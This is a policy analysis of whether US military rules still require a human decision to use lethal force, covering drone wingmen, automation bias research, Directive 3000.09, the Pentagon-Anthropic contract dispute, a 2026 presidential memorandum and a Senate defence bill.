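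| Aircraft | Share of the pilot's time | Average wait before the pilot looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.5 seconds |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 seconds |
| 3 | 75% | 22.5 seconds |
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing |

With three aircraft, a decision takes an average of 37.5 seconds including the wait, and in that time the two jets in the earlier example would get more than 22 kilometres closer to each other.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested something similar by asking 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people do markedly worse when they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the pilot in the example could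 handle two aircraft, since three would take 75 percent of the pilot's time. If flying the fighter took 40 percent, the pilot could handle only one.

Kendall explained in March 2023 that his planners reached the figure of 1,000 CCA by allotting two to each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. In the October 2026 demonstration, the pilot directed a single drone. Il Giornale's *Un drone da combattimento controllato da un caccia F-22* reported that directing several would need more testing, and suggested that doing so might favour fighters with a second seat for a weapons officer.

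The example probably exaggerates how often a CCA would ask for permission to shoot. The YFQ-44A carries its weapons on two hardpoints, one under each wing. With one missile on each, four aircraft have only eight shots, which the pilot could judge in two minutes in total. But several of those shots may come up in the same half minute, while the pilot is also trying not to be shot down. The pilot must also decide where the CCAs should search and when they should retreat.

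An air force could reduce the pilot's workload in the same ways as a drone swarm operator's, but having the pilot decide faster is cheaper and needs no change in policy. At five seconds a decision, the formula allows 12 aircraft, but it doesn't account for whether five seconds is long enough for the pilot to disagree with the software.

### Centaurs or minotaurs

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke think the centaur image has the likely division of labour backwards. Software is already good at identifying, tracking and ranking targets, while robots still struggle with mud, rubble and handling objects, so in many kinds of fighting it will be easier to replace the person who decides than the person who carries and loads. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and from where. The workers could not find the goods without the software, because it assigns storage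 locations by its own calculations.

Sparrow and Henschke expect the pace of war to push armies the same way. Once a system sees more of the battlefield than any soldier can, ignoring its advice endangers the soldier's comrades, so the advice gradually becomes an order in practice. They also make a moral case for minotaurs. Commanders should protect their troops from friendly fire and needless risk, so they may have a duty to let machines direct soldiers if fewer die that way. Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about this conclusion because it would allow machines to send people to their deaths. They add that anyone who thinks machines shouldn't command people will find it hard to explain why machines may kill people.

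The main part of this argument does not apply well to CCA. Sparrow and Henschke themselves say that machines already move well in the air, so the team does not need a human body. If software became clearly better than pilots at making decisions in air combat, the Air Force would have little reason to keep a pilot there to take the software's orders and could send the drones alone.

Sparrow and Henschke's point about trust applies much better. People who work with a reliable system tend to accept what it tells them, which is known as automation bias. They argue that if the person in the loop is unlikely ever to contradict the machine, the team is really a minotaur. They suspect this of the Army's C-RAM, a computer-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Doctrine requires a person to authorise each C-RAM engagement, and Paul Scharre, who made the centaur idea popular, had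 used C-RAM as a model to copy. By their argument, a pilot could approve every CCA shot and still not be in charge.

On a US Army War College podcast in June 2023, Scharre and Sparrow debated who is in charge. Scharre argues for the centaur on the grounds that people cope better with unforeseen situations and moral dilemmas. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the context often makes the choice simple, because every enemy fighter in a certain area may be a legitimate target. Their reply is persuasive for open war over the sea, but much less so for a crisis in which airliners are still flying and nobody is sure whether the war has begun.

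People do not always judge such cases better, either. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, while the ship's Aegis system recorded it climbing. If the crew had relied on the Aegis data, they might not have fired.

Defenders of the centaur can also say that controllers on the ground and in radar aircraft already tell fighter pilots where to fly and whom to attack, and that a pilot who follows them is still responsible for the shot. Sparrow and Henschke partly agree, writing that command by machines may not differ much, ethically, from command by people. They also call the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs "overdrawn", because a team that looks like a minotaur may itself answer to a human general. With a CCA, however, a general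 far from the fight cannot check whether a particular track is an enemy, so if the pilot doesn't check it either, no person does.

### Evidence on automation bias

Experiments could show how often pilots would defer to the software. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile. They varied whether advice came from a person or from artificial intelligence, and whether the adviser was said to be highly competent or less so, then looked at how the advice affected people's answers.

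People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described.

The result gives the Air Force some reason for hope, since it can train its pilots to know the software's weaknesses. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the demands of flying or the danger of combat. Fighter pilots know automation far better. They will also be busier, and a person who has no time to check a recommendation may follow it even if they know the software's weaknesses.

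An older laboratory study, which Sparrow and Henschke cite, is closer to a cockpit. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and advised them. Students with the computer missed about 41 percent of the events that it failed to point out, while those without it missed about 3 percent. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

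If the software proposes a wrong target once in 50 times and the pilot approving targets catches nine in ten of those errors, one proposal in 500 leads to a wrong shot. If the pilot catches only about 35 percent, as the students did, the rate is about one in 77. Trained pilots would probably do better than the students. But a pilot looking at a distant track may have no independent instrument to check, in which case approval adds little except delay.

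Training and organisation seem to change the outcome. Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared two missile-defence systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They linked the Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003 to the Army's heavy reliance on the automatic system, and described the Navy as leaving more control of Aegis to its crews. Two cases can't prove the point, and the *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship. But the comparison suggests that a promise to leave the decision to a person means more when the service also sets how much time that person has, what information they see and how often they practise rejecting the system's recommendations.

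### Where CCA stand on the four tests

CCA are the best evidence so far that a service accepted some loss of performance to require human consent. The directive allowed the Air Force to ask senior officials to approve a CCA that chooses its own targets, but the Air Force has ruled out autonomous use of weapons. If it means this literally, a CCA that loses contact with its operator can scout or go home, but it can't shoot, even with an enemy in front of it. Work's promise about offensive force went beyond the directive in the same way.

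Requiring a pilot's order to fire may restrict a CCA less than it seems to, however. If one order to engage counts as the decision, a CCA could finish the attack after losing its link, as Ukrainian drones with target lock do. The limit appears in a press release, and the software's written requirements are not public. A requirement that the software refuse to fire without a fresh command would be far stronger evidence of a limit than a general's description of a test.

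Nobody is known to have rejected a CCA design for giving the machine too much authority. Helfrich said the Air Force chose its two manufacturers based on schedule, cost and performance.

Kendall was sceptical of the limit, but his successors stated it more firmly than he did. Keeping it hasn't yet been a military disadvantage, because no CCA has fought. The pressure Kendall described will come only when a pilot loses a fight that the drone could have won alone.

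There are strong explanations besides the centaur doctrine for requiring a pilot's command to fire. The mission software is unfinished, and the Air Force has not chosen its main supplier. Pilots have run the service for most of its history, and they have their own reasons for wanting the final say over an armed drone flying beside them. An air force with no centaur doctrine would probably have made the same rule for its first CCA. These explanations would be weaker if the service still required a new command for each shot after the software became more accurate than its pilots at identifying aircraft.

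## Does United States policy still require a human decision to use force?

No Pentagon-wide rule requires a person to make each decision to fire, though the Air Force promises that a person will do so for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow for human judgment. With senior approval, a commander can meet that standard by launching a weapon that then finds its own targets. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered a new version of the directive, fought with an AI company over limits on autonomous weapons and told the military to move faster. By early December the 2023 text was still the only public version, and Congress had not finished a defence bill that might write the directive's central phrase into law.

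### What an official claimed about the directive

In June 2026 a defence official defended the department's rules in a statement to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The official said the Pentagon maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive contains no such sentence and does not require an operator to approve attacks. The claim is also wrong about practice if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, because crews using the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis air defences are "on the loop", meaning they supervise engagements rather than approve each one.

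The official may have meant only that some person always decides to use the weapon. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reads the directive this way. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, quotes her as writing that a person has to judge the situation and "decide to deploy the weapon", after which it may act by itself.

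On Sayler's reading, which fits the text, American policy requires a human decision to use force, but that decision is to send the weapon and may come long before a person or machine selects a particular target. The official also said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That statement is much closer to what the directive requires.

The statement was misleading and badly timed. Senators were deciding whether to require human judgment by law, and anyone who believed the official would have thought such a law unnecessary.

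### The January memorandum and the targeting doctrine

In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already called for an "AI-first" force in every part of the military. Basumallik and colleagues quote his line "speed wins" and his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want, and a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle is a clear example of poor alignment.

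The memorandum concerned AI in general and did not amend the directive. It could still affect weapons, because the officials who sign senior reviews work for Hegseth. They have to judge whether test results are good enough, and he had told them in writing which kind of mistake he minded less.

Memos that urge caution seem to have had less effect, judging by what officials told the Government Accountability Office. In four of 10 AI projects, they said the requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets. Ten projects are too few to show how common this is among the 300 or more. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, the share across all projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

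Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Targeting software used only by a small staff might not qualify.

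The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, bears more directly on who decides, since it describes a future in which AI initiates actions and people only monitor it. Commanders generally follow doctrine unless they have good reason not to, but doctrine cannot authorise a weapon that needs senior review. "Initiates actions" could also mean anything from moving a camera to launching a missile. Even so, two months before the official told NOTUS that a human had always been in the loop, the department's own doctrine had treated that arrangement as likely to change.

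### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fell out over their contract. Anthropic wanted it to restrict the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon resisted.

Such a restriction would have gone further than the directive, which lets senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons. If Pentagon policy had already required a person to make each lethal decision, agreeing to the restriction would have changed nothing in practice. The Pentagon's resistance therefore suggests that it wanted to keep the option of using fully autonomous weapons.

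The Pentagon may instead have objected to a company setting the limit. A supplier answers to its owners rather than voters, and can change its terms. If the military uses its software to plan attacks, a disagreement over those terms could leave troops without it during a war. A government could reasonably refuse to give a company that power while agreeing that people should make lethal decisions. But the Pentagon could have adopted the limit itself, in the directive or by supporting a law, and it has not publicly done so.

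Restrictions on autonomous weapons would not have kept AI out of targeting. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have been working at once. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility. Nobody has shown that AI recommended the school, and old data can mislead human planners too. But if somebody approved a strike like this one because of a wrong label, the official's assurance that a human is in the loop would still be true.

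The directive covers weapons, not software that only recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon system should change to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, its testing rules for weapons could apply to the software that helped plan the attacks on Iran, even when a person approved each attack.

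### What the presidential memorandum orders

President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review of it to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Until then, the Pentagon only had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every 10 years, Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense when the directive's 2023 version came out.

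The updated directive must be consistent with the administration's general policy on AI, which the memorandum also sets out. Parts of that policy could push the directive in different directions:

- **Speed.** Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official who wanted to drop senior review could call it one.
- **Testing.** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. This favours keeping the directive's testing rules.
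- **Command.** AI must respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. A machine therefore can't hold command authority, but a commander can still order an attack by a weapon that chooses its own targets.

The memorandum does not direct Hegseth to keep or drop the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that competitors have little regard for it. It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action", which describes a person on the loop.

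It also makes it harder for suppliers to impose their own limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, defence and intelligence agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. They can end a contract for default, which treats the company as at fault, or for convenience, which does not. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

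This clause does not mention Anthropic or autonomous weapons. A single refusal might not count as a repeated pattern, and a contract restriction does not itself give a supplier the ability to disable a model. But a company that runs a model on its own servers and cuts off customers who break its terms can prevent the model's use. Any supplier that wants to rule out autonomous weapons now has to consider whether it could lose all its national security work.

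### The case that the old process was too slow

The administration argues that delay is also dangerous. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and left the military dependent on single suppliers, while competitors kept fielding autonomous technology. In September Hegseth told troops at Quantico, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," as The Straits Times reported. Officials who review a weapon consider whom it might wrongly kill, but may not consider how many soldiers will die without it in the meantime. A weapon that arrives a year late may also face an enemy who has already adapted to it.

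Part of this argument has support outside the administration. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy could be outdated after six months and had to take account of what adversaries were doing. For that reason, yearly reviews make sense whichever way one wants the directive to change.

In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth applied the same reasoning to counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

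These rules are sensible for counter-drone weapons, which mostly attack machines and often protect people under attack. Senior officials reviewing autonomous weapons would find it easier to approve a weapon than to refuse it, because only refusal would need a written defence. But the written refusals would also be a record, perhaps a secret one, of weapons that the Pentagon rejected because a person had too little control.

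The administration has not publicly named an autonomous weapon that the directive delayed. In its memorandum, it complains about the adoption of AI in general, and much of the remedy is about access to commercial models. Replicator's managers blamed that programme's problems on late money, unready factories and unfinished software. The best evidence that the directive itself caused delay is the confusion over how to start a review under the 2012 version, a problem the 2023 revision addressed. Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told NOTUS that his team had drafted it to adapt to new technology. Reviews since 2023 have been secret, so a long delay could have happened without outsiders knowing.

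### The overdue revision

The president's 90-day deadline for the update, counted from 5 June, passed on 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and no revised text was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, since the president did not require publication.

Congress should find out before the public does. Basumallik and colleagues list three laws that require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees what it is doing with the directive:

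| Defence act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must send Congress |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons |
| 2025 | A yearly report, through 2029, on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2026 | Written notice within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Unlike the directive, these reporting requirements are law, but they only require the Pentagon to inform Congress and don't let the committees block a change or a waiver.

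Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, without waiting for a briefing, that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. His most original argument was that the United States could lose its right to base forces in an ally's territory or fly over it after an accident there, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one (Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and wanted answers by 26 June.

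He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* noted that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

Gallego's letter addresses the administration's own concern with speed, because losing a base slows a war more than a review does. But he gave no example of an accident that the current rules had prevented, and he did not ask for a person to approve each attack. He started from the existing standard and asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that limited the human judgment commanders and operators can exercise.

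A new text could loosen the rules without touching the phrase about human judgment, because much of the directive's effect comes from its definitions and exemptions. These are the clauses where a small change would matter most:

| Clause in the 2023 text | A change that would loosen it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A "specific target group" is a particular formation, not a type | A type of vehicle counts as a group | A drone that hunts for that type becomes semi-autonomous and skips senior review |
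| Supervised weapons are exempt only for defence | The exemption covers attack | The same drone needs only a person watching it |
| Officials approve before development and before fielding | One approval replaces two | Officials judge either plans without test results, or a finished weapon that is expensive to refuse |
| Attacks have limits of time and area | The area limit goes | A weapon can roam further than its commander intended |

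### The Senate committee's bill

On 10 June, five days after Trump signed his memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill. It contained the first rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that the committee had tried to put into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and included parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

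The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described it as essentially banning the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also prohibit using AI or autonomous technology to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

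NOTUS objected that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like. The objection is fair, since "appropriate" would be as vague in a law as it is in the directive. But the bill also adds practical requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to send its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

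If Ukrainian specialists are right that Russia's V2U drones have no modems, no one can supervise them after launch. The directive would let American officials approve a drone like that, but the Senate text's supervision requirement would probably forbid it. The requirement might still allow a drone that has a modem but loses its signal to jamming, because people can supervise it when the link works.

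Even under this bill, a person would not have to approve each target. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It assigned the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Horowitz said he was not very worried about changes to the directive, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. His directive is not law, and a later deputy secretary can replace it.

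### What happened to the bill

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but it stalled on 14 July, when a Senate motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, 10 short of the 60 it needed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The disagreement over the bill went well beyond autonomous weapons, and there is no sign that the clauses on human judgment caused the defeat.

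The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. An earlier draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, so both chambers had at least considered the subject. Staff from the two committees began negotiating a common text before the Senate voted. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that they were still working on it. No final text was public in early December, so it was unknown whether the Senate's language on human judgment would survive.

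If Congress does not enact the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped to write the language, is in line to chair the Senate committee. If the bill expires, or passes without the language, he could put it in the next year's bill, although Trump could veto that.

### Did the limit survive when dropping it would have paid?

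The result of this third test of whether a stated limit constrained anything depends on which limit is meant. The directive never included Robert Work's promise that a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon resisted putting something close to that promise into a binding contract. American diplomats also worked against firmer language in Geneva. The Pentagon could have had other reasons for both choices and still wanted to keep Work's promise, but together they look more like an effort to protect its freedom to build autonomous weapons.

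The directive's standard has remained in place at least three months longer than a president who wanted change had allowed. Its survival is weak evidence that it constrains the Pentagon, because dropping it would gain little. Officials can already approve a weapon that picks its own targets, and they can waive the review in an emergency.

The services' voluntary statements are better evidence of restraint. The Air Force made its promise about CCA in July, the month after Trump ordered the military in a memorandum to move faster. The Republican majority on a Senate committee also accepted rules that are stricter in places than the Pentagon's. These choices suggest that some people with the power to weaken human control still support it.

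None of them had to hold up in the kind of war Work feared, in which an enemy cuts communications links and gains an advantage by letting machines decide. In Iran, American forces could plan attacks on fixed targets and have people approve them, if only quickly. The limit would come under more pressure if a commander asked to use weapons that choose their own targets. If the deputy secretary granted an urgent waiver, the Pentagon would have 30 days to explain the decision to Congress.
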